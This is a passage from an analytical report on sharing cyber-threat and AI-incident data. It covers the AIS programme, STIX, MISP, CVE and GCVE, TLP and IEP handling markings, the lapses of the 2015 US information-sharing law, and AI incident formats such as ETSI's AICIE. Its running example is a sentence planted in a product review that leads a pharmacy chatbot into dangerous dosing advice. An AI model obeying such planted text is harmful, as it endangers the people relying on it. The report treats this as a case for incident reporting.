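The number of indicators shared is a poor guide to whether recipients can act on them. For its 2020 audit, DHS OIG asked 17 participants about the quality of the indicators. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do, and six had to add information from elsewhere. Five called the programme effective or helpful. In 2022, DHS OIG again found limited progress on quality.

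The 2025 audit reports a more favourable view, but based on little evidence. DHS OIG contacted 135 participants and heard from ten, all private organisations. The ones it interviewed found AIS useful. Satisfied participants may well have been more likely to reply, and the responses would not include those who had already left.

CERT Australia's smaller scheme offers clearer examples of partners acting on shared data. During ransomware campaigns it released new indicators each morning, and its partners' systems automatically added them to block lists. Smith, writing for APNIC, credits this with stopping attacks that email filters had missed. One partner noticed that a particular mailing script always delivered the same type of malware, so it quarantined every email the script sent and no longer needed an ever-growing list of senders and addresses.

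Smith does not say how many attacks were stopped, and warns that automatic blocking can backfire. Malware sometimes contacts a legitimate site such as Facebook to check that the infected computer is online. If a sender lists that site without explaining why, recipients may block it.

#### Why participants left

Between 2020 and 2024, AIS lost 65% of its participants. The audits mention several likely causes but don't establish how much each contributed. In 2017 and 2018, CISA had no staff dedicated to the programme, and the programme's manager went from spending 50% of their working time on it to 20%. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that a later audit also blamed weak outreach. According to The Record, the same audit criticised CISA over missing information about the programme's funding.

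Participants also had practical reasons to lose interest. CISA officials told DHS OIG that many security products still supported the latest versions of STIX and TAXII inconsistently, so agencies could not load shared indicators into their tools. Recipients struggled to identify the indicators relevant to their sector, and some had limited storage on the devices that would use them. Commercial services had also improved, and CISA acknowledges that they now meet most organisations' needs and that security teams value context and precision more than volume.

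The change to STIX 2 cannot explain the largest loss of participants. Participation halved in 2021, but CISA did not introduce its STIX 2.1 service until March 2022. Another 47 participants left in 2023, the year CISA shut down the old version. Some may have left because upgrading was not worth the trouble, but the dates alone can't show that.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or more than $100,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. That may be good value if one shared indicator stops a serious attack on a hospital or power company, but nobody has published figures that would show whether it is.

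### IODEF and OpenIOC

The first version of IODEF came out in 2007, before STIX. Engineers later revised the specification and added a JSON form, but this isn't evidence that response teams used it. Teams often exchange IODEF reports privately, so the number of reports is hard to estimate, but the format rarely appears in public feeds. Jin and colleagues include STIX and MISP, but not IODEF, in their examples of formats for structured threat data.

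Mandiant, a security company that investigated major breaches, created OpenIOC, an XML format for describing the traces an attacker leaves on a computer or network. The company gave away tools for writing these descriptions and searching for matches. In 2013 it published a widely read report on APT1, a Chinese hacking group, with indicators in OpenIOC.

Much of the industry moved from OpenIOC to another format, and OpenIOC development eventually stopped, even though the APT1 release should have been an ideal launch. People wanted the data, the tools were free, and recipients could search for APT1 immediately. The indicators remained useful after the move. By 2015, the threat data that Splunk supplied with its security product included APT1 examples from the STIX website.

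OpenIOC may have been less widely adopted than STIX partly because it belonged to a single vendor, so competitors had little incentive to build on it. STIX had government backing and later moved to OASIS, a neutral standards body. OpenIOC could also describe only what to look for, so an organisation that wanted to record who was behind an attack, or what to do about it, needed another format.

### MISP began as a working tool

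Christophe Vandeplas, who worked on security for the Belgian military, started MISP in 2011. Vandeplas was frustrated that colleagues shared indicators in emails and PDF files, which software could not easily search, and wrote a program to store them. NATO and CIRCL, an incident response team in Luxembourg, later helped develop it. The developers documented the data format after people had started using the software.

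This order of events matters because a format without software is useful only once somebody else adopts it, whereas a single team can use MISP from the first day as a searchable record of its own cases. If a second team installs it, the two can connect their servers. Neither has to write code to produce the format, because MISP generates it whenever a user saves an event.

MISP therefore combines support and publication, and synchronisation handles much of the consumption. It is harder to establish whether recipients act on the data, because a server can receive thousands of events that nobody reads, and the number of installations does not measure how many attacks they have stopped.

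MISP can also import and export STIX, so a pharmacy could enter its warning in MISP and send a STIX file to a partner who uses different software. Because the same record may exist in both formats, it is hard to tell which is more widely used.

### CVE and the risk of a single catalogue

CVE has the strongest record on all four measures. MITRE launched it in 1999 to give each publicly known software vulnerability one identifier. Before then, two security products could use different names for the same vulnerability, so a customer could not easily tell whether both had detected it.

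Today vulnerability scanners list their findings by CVE number. Software companies put the numbers in their security notices, and many assign the numbers for their own products. Administrators use the numbers to find the right patch. Since 2021 CISA has maintained a list, identified by CVE number, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and federal civilian agencies must fix these by set deadlines.

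This success made CVE's users dependent on one organisation and one funder. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, but security teams around the world had seen how easily the catalogue could have stopped.

That month CIRCL introduced GCVE, a decentralised system for vulnerability identifiers. Each participating organisation receives its own number and can then issue identifiers without requesting them, individually or in blocks, from a central body. GCVE reserves authority number 0 for the CVE programme, so an existing CVE number also works within GCVE after a prefix containing that 0, and nobody has to relabel old records.

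GCVE gains resilience but is more prone to duplicate identifiers. If two organisations each assign an identifier to the same vulnerability, somebody has to notice and link the two. CVE has this problem too, but its rules about who may assign numbers for which products reduce it. It is too early to tell whether GCVE will be widely used for new vulnerabilities, but AICIE (AI Common Incident Expression), the AI incident format that ETSI published in March 2026, already borrows from it.

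### VERIS and FIRE

The telecommunications company Verizon created VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, to count security incidents consistently, a different purpose from that of STIX or MISP. A VERIS record includes who caused the incident, what they did, which assets they affected and how. Security companies, police forces and other organisations contribute cases, and Verizon publishes the pooled statistics in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report.

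Some contributors record their cases directly in VERIS. Others keep data in their own formats and Verizon converts it, which spares them the work of learning VERIS and converting the data themselves. That work would otherwise deter them from contributing.

VERIS often gives contributors something back, but the statistics are a weak incentive by themselves because anyone can download the report. Contributors may also value the public credit, the contact with Verizon's analysts, or the chance to see their own kind of case represented. Of the four measures, VERIS does well on publication, though only by a limited group, and on consumption of the finished statistics. Few people outside that group exchange individual VERIS records, and if a reader changes a security budget after seeing the report, there is no record of it.

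The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE offers authorities a common format for the incident reports that financial companies must send them. Without one, a bank that operates in several countries may have to report the same computer failure to several authorities, each with its own form.

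*Incident Details*, part of an online guide to FIRE, shows how the format balances short forms against complete records. A bank files initial, intermediate and final reports, and more fields become required as it learns more. For example, the type of incident is optional in the initial report but required from the intermediate report onwards, while the time of detection is required only in the final report.

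Other choices may limit how well different authorities can combine their data. Each authority defines its own list of reasons for requiring a report. The bank's internal incident number is optional, although related reports would normally use it to refer to one another. Technical indicators go in a free-text field, with advice to use a STIX-compatible notation where possible.

The Financial Stability Board cannot force national authorities to use FIRE. If an authority requires it, the banks it supervises will have to report incidents in that format even if they don't find it helpful. It is too soon to judge FIRE by whether recipients read the reports or act on them.

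The differences between the formats look like this:

| Format | Support | Publication | Consumption | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IODEF | Some specialist tools | Little in public | Largely unknown | Largely unknown |
| OpenIOC | Free tools from Mandiant | Some early reports, little now | Partly through conversion to STIX | Early searches for known attackers |
| STIX | Common for reading, patchier for writing | Concentrated in a few sources | Common in security products | Some good examples, few measurements |
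| MISP | Built into the platform | Routine among its users | Automatic between connected servers | Few measurements |
| CVE | Standard in vulnerability tools | Routine for software companies | Routine for security teams | Patching, sometimes under legal deadlines |
| GCVE | Early | Early | Early | Too soon to judge |
| VERIS | Limited | A fixed circle of contributors | Mostly as annual statistics | Hard to trace |
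| FIRE | Early | Depends on authorities | Depends on authorities | Too soon to judge |

### Five possible explanations

Simplicity explains part of this pattern. A CVE record requires very little information, and complexity was one of the main reasons for replacing STIX 1. Plain lists of malicious addresses also remain popular, despite attempts to offer richer formats. But OpenIOC had a narrower scope than STIX 1 and was still less widely adopted. IODEF did not become popular either, although a valid report needs only a few fields.

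One problem is that a format can be simple for the sender but awkward for the recipient. Free text, for example, is the easiest thing to write and among the hardest to process. More than half of the STIX indicators that Jin and colleagues examined used prose, which probably saved their publishers time but made more work for every recipient.

Free tools helped MISP, but OpenIOC had them too, and AIS is free for participants. Price probably matters less than whether the software solves a problem for its first user. MISP did this even for a team with no partners. A tool that only converts existing notes into a standard file adds work until somebody wants the file.

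This overlaps with the explanation that contributors need a benefit. AIS is a good example, since participants could receive everyone else's indicators without sharing their own, and nearly all of them did so in the early years. Commercial interests can further discourage sharing. Jesus, Bains and Chang note in *Sharing Is Caring* that threat feeds nearly always come from specialised businesses, which have a commercial interest in not publishing their findings quickly.

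Yet benefit to the contributor doesn't explain why only a few AIS participants shared data, since all of them could receive it on the same terms. It also doesn't fully explain the adoption of VERIS, whose statistics are available to everyone. The effort required to share may matter as much as the benefit. The company that supplied most AIS indicators in 2024 passed on its customers' data through one connection, so each customer probably had little or no extra work.

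Legal mandates can produce reports, but they do not explain the spread of MISP or the early success of CVE. Security teams had relied on CVE for two decades before CISA set deadlines based on CVE numbers. Some official instructions are also weaker than others. In January 2016 the White House told federal agencies to participate actively in AIS. The number of federal participants rose to 52 in 2020 and fell to 18 by 2024.

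Mandates are also slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) found that important details of the rules were still uncertain in September 2026. Even when such rules take effect, they ensure only that the government receives reports, not that useful information from them reaches other companies.

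Common identifiers best explain CVE's adoption, since providing them was its whole purpose. They let a scanner, a software company and an administrator refer to the same vulnerability even if they use entirely different systems. The lack of common names causes trouble elsewhere. Jin and colleagues cite one hacking group that different publishers call "Lazarus Group", "Guardians of Peace" or "Whois Team".

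But MISP grew without a universal name for each attack, and STIX gives every object an identifier without ensuring that two organisations use the same one for the same thing. An identifier also has to refer to something stable, such as a numbered version of a plug-in, and a model's tendency to obey hidden text may not be stable.

Several of these causes occurred together, so we cannot tell from these cases how much each contributed. MISP was free, fairly simple and useful to a team working alone. CVE was also free and simple, had stable public funding for most of its history, and supplied the common identifiers. Once enough people used either one, its popularity became another reason to adopt it, just as the existing users of STIX had reassured CERT Australia.

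The move from STIX 1 to STIX 2 comes closest to an experiment on simplicity, because the format became simpler while AIS kept the same operator, the same price and broadly the same law. Participation kept falling, from 135 in 2022 to 88 in 2023, before recovering slightly to 105. Simplicity may have made little difference, or the cost of switching, weak outreach and better commercial services may have outweighed its benefits.

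## Who may see shared threat data: markings, sharing groups and legal protection

The pharmacy chain could have all the right software and still not share its warning about the fake rota. The warning reveals that a manager opened the attachment and that an attacker has her password, and the chain may not want customers, rival chains or a data protection regulator to know that.

Whether the chain is willing to send the record depends on confidentiality, trust and legal protection, which people often confuse. Confidentiality concerns who may read the record, trust concerns why the sender expects recipients to follow the rules, and legal protection concerns what happens if the record still reaches a court, a regulator or a rival. The chain can have one without the others. Ten security managers who have known each other for years may trust one another completely, but a court can still order any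 of them to hand over their emails. Similarly, a law that blocks lawsuits doesn't stop newspapers from reporting the incident.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams usually state confidentiality rules with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which a British government centre established in 1999. FIRST, a worldwide association of incident response teams, took charge of standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022.

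The rules in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* fill three pages. A recipient must get the sender's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows, and the sender may add further restrictions. The labels are easy to learn, but each is awkward to use in some ordinary situation.

TLP:RED information is for the individual recipients only. Suppose a researcher tells the pharmacy's security manager, under TLP:RED, about the sentence hidden in the syrup review. She needs the web team to remove it, but she isn't allowed to tell them why. The researcher probably chose the wrong label, and the manager has to ask for permission to share the information before she can act.

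TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits information to people in the recipient's organisation who need to know it. FIRST allows "organisation" to be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body. If a sector centre with 400 member pharmacies receives the record, the marking could be read as limiting it to the centre's own staff or as allowing all 400 pharmacies to have it.

TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients, which FIRST defines as those who receive cybersecurity services from it. This suits a security company with customers to protect. But the developer of the chatbot's model is the pharmacy's supplier, not its client, so the pharmacy can't forward an AMBER report to the one company able to change the model.

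TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, but not through public channels. If nobody has defined the community, recipients should assume it means people who work in cybersecurity. A hospital pharmacist who studies medication errors falls outside that group, though she might make better use of the chatbot report than anyone in the group.

Recipients may share information marked TLP:CLEAR with anyone, subject to copyright. Putting this label on the pharmacy's letter about the boy would not make it lawful to publish his medical details, and nobody could recall the letter once it had been shared.

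FIRST did not design TLP to handle licences or encryption, or to override freedom of information laws. A public hospital that receives a GREEN record may therefore have to release it when a journalist asks.

### The Information Exchange Policy

TLP also does not cover what a recipient may do with information apart from passing it on. In a 2016 call for participants, FIRST argued that senders needed to specify more than onward sharing, and that people disagreed about which uses a sender had permitted. The result was the Information Exchange Policy (IEP). FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (2019) defines version 2.0.

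OASIS's *STIX 2.1 IEP2.0 marking definition* turns the policy into fields that a program can read. The sender states whether recipients must encrypt the data when they send it on, whether they may warn other victims, whether they may resell it, and whether they must or must not name the sender. One field holds a TLP colour, so IEP adds to TLP rather than replacing it.

The field for permitted actions has no equivalent in TLP. It has five settings:

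- Take no action and use the information only as background.
- Contact the sender before acting.
- Act only inside the recipient's own network, for example by blocking `rota@staff-rota.example` in the mail filter.
- Also take indirect action outside it, such as looking up who registered the domain, as long as the attacker won't notice.
- Take any action, including asking the hosting company to shut the domain down.

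A police force that is watching the attacker would care a great deal about the difference between the last two.

The policy has start and end dates but no field for when the recipient must delete the data. The STIX version still accepts the old TLP label "white" and has no value for "clear" or "amber+strict", although it was created four months after TLP 2.0 came out. It also requires external references, but two of its three examples omit them.

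There are no firm figures on how widely either scheme is used. *TLP 2.0 is here* (Kopriva, 2022) describes TLP as common in incident response and in security more widely. Consistent with this, STIX has TLP built in, and when FIRST changed the labels, CISA asked MITRE to work out how to express the new ones in STIX 2.1, according to OASIS's *Proposed STIX extension for TLP 2.0*.

There are fewer signs that people use the Information Exchange Policy (IEP) framework from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). MISP's developers added version 1.0 as a set of tags. According to the STIX 2.1 standard, a later version is expected to include IEP, but for now IEP is only an extension, which recipients may ignore.

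TLP is almost certainly more widely used than IEP, perhaps because anyone can type "TLP:AMBER" in the subject line of an email. An IEP marking in STIX has 11 required fields. Organisations can reduce the work by writing a policy once and reusing it, but somebody still has to write the first one and persuade recipients to install software that reads it.

### Markings inside the data

STIX attaches a restriction to a record by referring to a separate "marking definition" object. The reference can cover a whole object or a single field. In this shortened version of the pharmacy's indicator, the whole object is AMBER but the description is RED:

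```json
{
  "type": "indicator", "id": "indicator--1",
  "description": "The manager of our Leeds branch opened the file.",
  "pattern": "[email-addr:value = 'rota@staff-rota.example']",
  "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--amber"],
  "granular_markings": [
    { "selectors": ["description"],
      "marking_ref": "marking-definition--red" }
  ]
}
```

OASIS's *Using Granular Markings* gives a similar example. A fictional sender marks an indicator's description RED because it contains sensitive intelligence about the attacker, and gives other fields less restrictive labels.

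OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) has no rule for interpreting several markings on the same object or field, and leaves this to the type of marking or to the group that shares the data. A human reader, though, would assume that RED takes priority for the description.

The new TLP labels cause another difficulty because STIX 2.1 is older than TLP 2.0. The GitHub user chadillac asked the maintainers of a STIX software library to add CLEAR and AMBER+STRICT to its standard settings, and was referred to an extension. A sender can therefore mark a record AMBER+STRICT correctly, but the recipient's software may not recognise the label.

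MISP's distribution setting controls which accounts and servers receive an event at all, whereas a STIX marking is an instruction that the recipient has to follow. The narrowest level is the sender's own organisation. "This community only" adds the other organisations on the same server and those that run directly connected servers. "Connected communities" reaches one server further, and "all communities" sets no limit. When an event set to "connected communities" is copied to another server, MISP lowers the copy's setting to "this community only" so that the event doesn't keep spreading.

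For finer control, the sender can choose a sharing group, a set of organisations that agree to exchange records under common rules. Its members may use different servers. A single attribute can also have a narrower setting than the event that contains it. The pharmacy could share the attacker's address with the whole community but the branch's name with only three other chains.

An organisation that joins a sharing group in June can read what the group shared in April, which the senders may not have expected. STIX avoids the equivalent problem with markings by not allowing new versions of a marking definition. Otherwise, as OASIS explains, someone could change "Reuse Allowed" to "Reuse Prohibited" and alter the terms of every object that refers to the definition.

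The administrator of a MISP server can read everything on it, whatever the distribution setting. TLP labels in MISP are ordinary tags, so an event tagged TLP:RED and set to "all communities" will spread to other servers unless an administrator has created a rule to block events with that tag.

### One record, three hops

Suppose the pharmacy chain sends the indicator above to a sharing centre for its sector. The centre passes it to a security company, which passes it to a customer. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Data Markings*, which documents a commercial threat intelligence platform, lets us guess fairly precisely what could happen if all three recipients used that platform.

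The sharing centre's platform ignores markings on single fields when it loads the record. It keeps them in a stored copy of the original, but the working record has only one label, AMBER, which now also covers the sentence about the Leeds manager that was marked RED.

The centre then publishes a feed for its members. Whoever configures a feed can override the TLP label on everything in it. If somebody set this feed to GREEN months ago for routine lists of malicious addresses, the security company receives the AMBER record as GREEN.

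The customer's software requests only indicators from the security company, as in the TAXII request for everything added since Monday. The reply can leave out the separate object that defines GREEN. The platform does not look up missing marking definitions, so the customer may end up with a record that has no working label. The label is also lost if the customer copies the address into a plain block list, which has no place for one.

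By this point a sentence meant for one analyst is on a stranger's computer with no restriction, though nobody knowingly broke a rule. Other products may handle markings better, and EclecticIQ's applies the stricter label when an object has two TLP colours. But the chain would be wiser to leave the Leeds manager out of the record and mention her by phone to the one analyst who needs to know.

### Whom the sender has to trust

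Software can't guarantee that recipients will respect a label, so senders look for other reassurance, such as a signed membership agreement, the threat of expulsion, or long experience with the same people. How much reassurance they need depends on who receives the record first.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Whom the sender must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hub that removes the sender's name | Other members learning the victim's identity | The hub, which knows it |
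| Sector centre | Outsiders reading the record | The centre's staff and every member that receives the record |
| Direct exchange between peers | Leaks or misuse by an intermediary | Each peer, often a competitor |
| Government recipient | Lawsuits and public-records requests, if the law provides for it | Officials, and the barriers between them and regulators |

A hub that removes names appeals to companies that fear embarrassment. AIS, the US government's indicator exchange, withholds a sender's identity unless the sender agrees to reveal it. In MISP, an organisation can ask another to publish an event in its place. But recipients then can't judge how reliable the sender is or ask it a question directly. Details in a warning, such as a mention of 14 branch managers and a pharmacy rota, may also identify the sender even when its name is removed.

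An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body for one industry. American industries began setting up ISACs in the late 1990s, after a presidential directive encouraged them to, and the space industry has had one since 2019, according to Visner (2026), who chairs that centre's board. Members share similar systems and attackers, so a warning from one is likely to help the rest. But members are also rivals, and as a centre admits more of them, each knows less about who will read a record.

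A centre can also deal with the government for its members. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes how a group of companies could exchange data and let their sector's sharing organisation submit it to the government.

Direct exchange needs no intermediary, and the sender can choose exactly who receives the data. It becomes laborious as the group grows, because every pair needs its own agreement. Ten pharmacy chains would need 45 agreements, and 40 chains would need 780.

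A government can combine reports from many industries with its own intelligence, and can warn a whole country. But it includes regulators and prosecutors, and journalists can request its records. A company that would tell another company's security team about a stolen password may hesitate to tell the government, unless the law restricts what officials can do with the information.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

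Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to deal with this reluctance. The Act shares its initials with the agency CISA, which Congress created three years later.

An American pharmacy chain could rely on the Act to send its warning. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share a threat indicator or a defensive measure with another company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. Before sharing, the company must remove any information that isn't directly related to the threat and that it knows to be personal, or use software that does so.

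Recipients outside the federal government must obey any lawful restriction that the sender places on the data. This probably gives a label such as TLP:AMBER some legal force even between companies that have not signed an agreement, although the section of the law that requires compliance sets no penalty for ignoring a label.

The rest of the protections, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, cover most of the places where a shared record could cause trouble:

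| Risk to the sender | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues over the sharing | The court must promptly dismiss the case | When the recipient is the federal government, the sender must use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, with a few exceptions |
| Sharing with a rival breaks antitrust law | The Act exempts exchanges that help to prevent, investigate or limit a threat | No exchange of prices, customer lists or competitive plans |
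| A journalist requests the record from an agency | The agency must withhold it | Other laws may require disclosure in a criminal prosecution |
| A regulator uses the record against the sender | Regulators may not use it to take action over lawful activities | It may inform new rules on cybersecurity |
| The sender loses trade secret protection or legal privilege | Giving data to the federal government waives neither | The sender must have had that protection to begin with |

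The liability protection covers only the act of sharing, so customers could still sue over the breach if the stolen password exposed their prescriptions.

Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act also does not override any agreement between companies, including terms of service. If a supplier's contract forbids the pharmacy to disclose test results, the Act does not remove that restriction.

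The same section gives federal agencies no power to make a company's access to indicators depend on what it contributes, so CISA can't rely on the Act to expel participants who never contribute, as a private sharing group can. This may help explain why so few AIS participants contributed.

The Act also doesn't cover everything that companies and officials discuss. A separate arrangement called CIPAC used to protect conversations between several companies and the government. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in February that companies still did not know whether CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR, would offer the same protection.

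Privacy was one of the main worries when Congress debated the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent reviews by inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act.

It is less clear how far the Act covers AI, which it does not mention specifically. The planted review would probably qualify as an indicator because somebody used it to attack a system, but dangerous advice that no attacker caused would not. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what companies need for AI. He would still like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

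#### Two lapses and a series of short renewals

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Information shared before a lapse stays protected.

The second renewal ran until 30 September 2026 and changed only the expiry date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. A stopgap funding bill then moved that date to 11 December. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported on 8 December that a new House spending bill would extend the Act again. The protections will lapse for a third time unless that bill or another becomes law by the 11 December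 deadline.

The Act has support from both parties, the White House and industry, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, will accept a long renewal only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. That amendment has little to do with sharing indicators. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035.

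#### Whether the lapses changed sharing

In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service warned that if the Act expired, companies might become less willing to share, and the exchange of threat information and the market for security services might collapse. No such collapse happened during the two lapses. Just before the first, Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA would keep AIS running. About a month into that lapse, The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) quoted Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, as saying that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady". Andersen credited relationships and practical need, but still wanted Congress to renew the Act for ten years.

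People in industry noticed more of a difference. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) cites the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing centre, who found companies less willing to share with the federal government. The FBI and CISA also seemed to be sending back less information. Some people, including a director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, reported that lawyers took part in more of the discussions before companies shared anything. FDD adds that some companies said they would keep sharing and others declined to say.

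A year after the first lapse, Daniel had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more.

All of this comes from people who want Congress to renew the Act, and none of them gives a count of what companies shared before, during and after a lapse. The first lapse also coincided with a government shutdown, so the drop in information from the FBI and CISA may have been due more to absent staff than to missing legal protection.

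Companies also had good reason to expect the protection to return, because senators introduced a bill during the first lapse that would have covered sharing retroactively. What companies did in those six weeks is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if the Act ended for good. Established partners could rely on habit and existing agreements, so a permanent end would probably do most to deter companies that had never shared before.

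## Formats for AI incident reports

The pharmacy chain could use any of several AI incident formats to report the boy's night in hospital. Governments and standards bodies have mostly designed theirs around the harm to people, whereas security researchers want more detail on the attacker, the model and its defences.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

The reporting framework that Perset, Aranda and Rispal wrote for the OECD in February 2025 consists of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) reprints the full list, which looks like this in shortened form:

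| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; countries; name and version of the system; its developer or deployer |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; any link to unintended or wrongful use of the system |
| People and planet | | People or groups affected; effects on human rights; AI principles concerned |
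| Economic context | | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | | Link to the training data |
| AI model | | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | | Task; highest level of autonomy |
| Other | | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

These criteria suit an official who wants to count harm by country, industry or type. The pharmacy could choose "physical" as the type of harm, "consumer" and "children" as the people affected, and "interaction support/chatbots" as the task.

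They suit developers less well because the date, system name and system version are optional. A report that an unnamed chatbot recommended a double dose of paracetamol, with no date or version, would be valid, but nobody could use it to fix the fault.

Some of the fixed answers also combine things that an investigator would keep apart. One option for how the system relates to the incident, "overreliance and intentional misuse", covers both the mother who trusted the chatbot and the person who planted the false instruction. The pharmacy could explain the difference in free text, but a program that counts the options would put both in the same category.

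### The ISO/IEC working draft

The OECD had asked for the standard ISO/IEC 25870. When Garris presented it, the working draft had 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis, and other. The largest category, incident information, describes the harm. The draft is meant to be "minimally sufficient". It is also meant to stay compatible with the OECD's framework, so software should be able to convert an OECD record to the draft's format, though the converted record would lack anything the draft adds.

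The standard will not specify who should report which events to whom. Two countries could therefore both adopt it even if one collects reports only of deaths and the other collects reports of every near miss.

### ETSI's directory and common container

ETSI's AICIE specification has two kinds of record. One helps people find collections of incident reports, and the other holds a report.

The directory record has five mandatory fields (version, type of resource, name, address and contact) and two optional ones (access restrictions and additional details). An association of pharmacies with its own database of chatbot incidents could list it in a directory with an email address and the note "Members only". A directory can also list other directories, so anyone can start one and copy entries from the rest without asking a central body. ETSI borrowed this part from GCVE.

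The directory makes reports easier to find but not to combine, because each database it lists can use any schema. ETSI's own schema provides a common format for reports, with 30 fields made up of the OECD's 29 criteria and the specification's version number. Only the version number and the OECD's seven mandatory criteria are compulsory.

#### Problems in the published text

Anyone who tries to exchange reports using version 1.1.1, the text of March 2026, will run into several problems.

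The first part of the specification defines an AICIE identifier as a string that uniquely identifies an incident, but neither the directory record nor the container has a field for one. If the pharmacy sent a report on Monday and a correction on Friday, the recipient's software could count them as two incidents. The pharmacy could put a number in the title, but other senders might put theirs at the end of the description or leave it out.

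The container has no handling marking either. Its "usage rights" field records the AI system's licence, with values such as "non-commercial". The directory's access field applies to a whole resource, so it can't separate the public reports in a database from the confidential ones. A sender could type TLP:AMBER in the field for additional information, where a person might notice it, but software would not check there for a marking.

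The rules about the submitter contradict each other. The main text of the ETSI container requires a name, affiliation, physical address and usable email address, so nobody can report anonymously except through an intermediary. The JSON schema in the annex accepts only one of six categories for the submitter, such as "AI system user". No report can satisfy both, because the schema rejects the details that the text requires. The annex is normative, meaning that it is a binding part of the specification, so programmers can't ignore the schema.

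In any case, the container's schema has the same kind of punctuation errors as the directory's, so no program can load it as it stands. One of its lists begins like this:

```text
"enum": [
  "direct cause"
  "contributing factor",
```

The comma after "direct cause" is missing. Later, two values lack closing quotation marks, and the date's day, month and year fields have nothing after the colons.

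Somebody could fix the punctuation in an hour, but would then have to make decisions about the content:

- The text lets a sender choose several types of harm and add others, but the schema accepts exactly one from the list. The pharmacy could not record both the boy's physical harm and his mother's distress.
- The severity list contains "incident" twice and omits "disaster", which is in the OECD's list and which ETSI defines in the first part of the specification.
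- The list of tasks omits the OECD's "content generation", an odd gap for a format published after the spread of text and image generators.
- The schema misspells the name of the field for incidents that involve several AI systems. Software that used the correct spelling would fill in a field that the schema does not define, and most validators would let it through unchecked.

Two teams that repaired the schema separately could easily produce incompatible versions. Most of the faults look like drafting errors that a corrected edition could remove. Adding an identifier and a marking would take more work, because ETSI would have to decide who issues the identifiers and which labels the marking uses.

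### Formats for attacks and flaws

MITRE's scheme for sharing AI incidents builds on STIX, so many security tools can already read its identifiers and markings. But because the standard STIX incident object is a stub, details about the AI model have to go into free text or an extension.

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) write in *Position* that MITRE's scheme is similar to their own proposal for reporting AI security incidents, but they want more detail about the system's intended purpose, its supply chain and the security measures already in place. They asked 12 industry experts what a report should contain, then compared the answers with existing databases and with model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models.

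The result has more than 25 questions. Some are about the AI system, including where its data, code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) came from. Others are about the attack, such as what the attacker intended, which parts of the system they could reach and which defences failed to stop them.

Three of the researchers tested a draft by using it to label incidents from existing databases. They mostly agreed, but differed over how to classify harm, in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems. A harm field on a security form may therefore produce inconsistent answers if the people filling it in know a lot about attacks but little about harm.

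The AI Flaw Report describes a weakness in a system, whether or not it has caused an incident. Longpre and colleagues proposed the format in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), before they built their reporting tool. Each report includes an identifier, a status and the system versions concerned, and the reporter may stay anonymous.

Other fields depend on the kind of flaw. Someone reporting a vulnerability supplies a working demonstration, while someone reporting a hazard supplies examples, files for repeating the test and a statistical argument that the problem is real. The pharmacy's 62 dangerous answers to 200 questions would fit well in the hazard fields. The OECD's closest equivalent is a free-text field for the steps to reproduce an incident. ETSI reprints the AI Flaw Report's schema in an annex, but took the container's fields from the OECD.

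### The breach of Hugging Face

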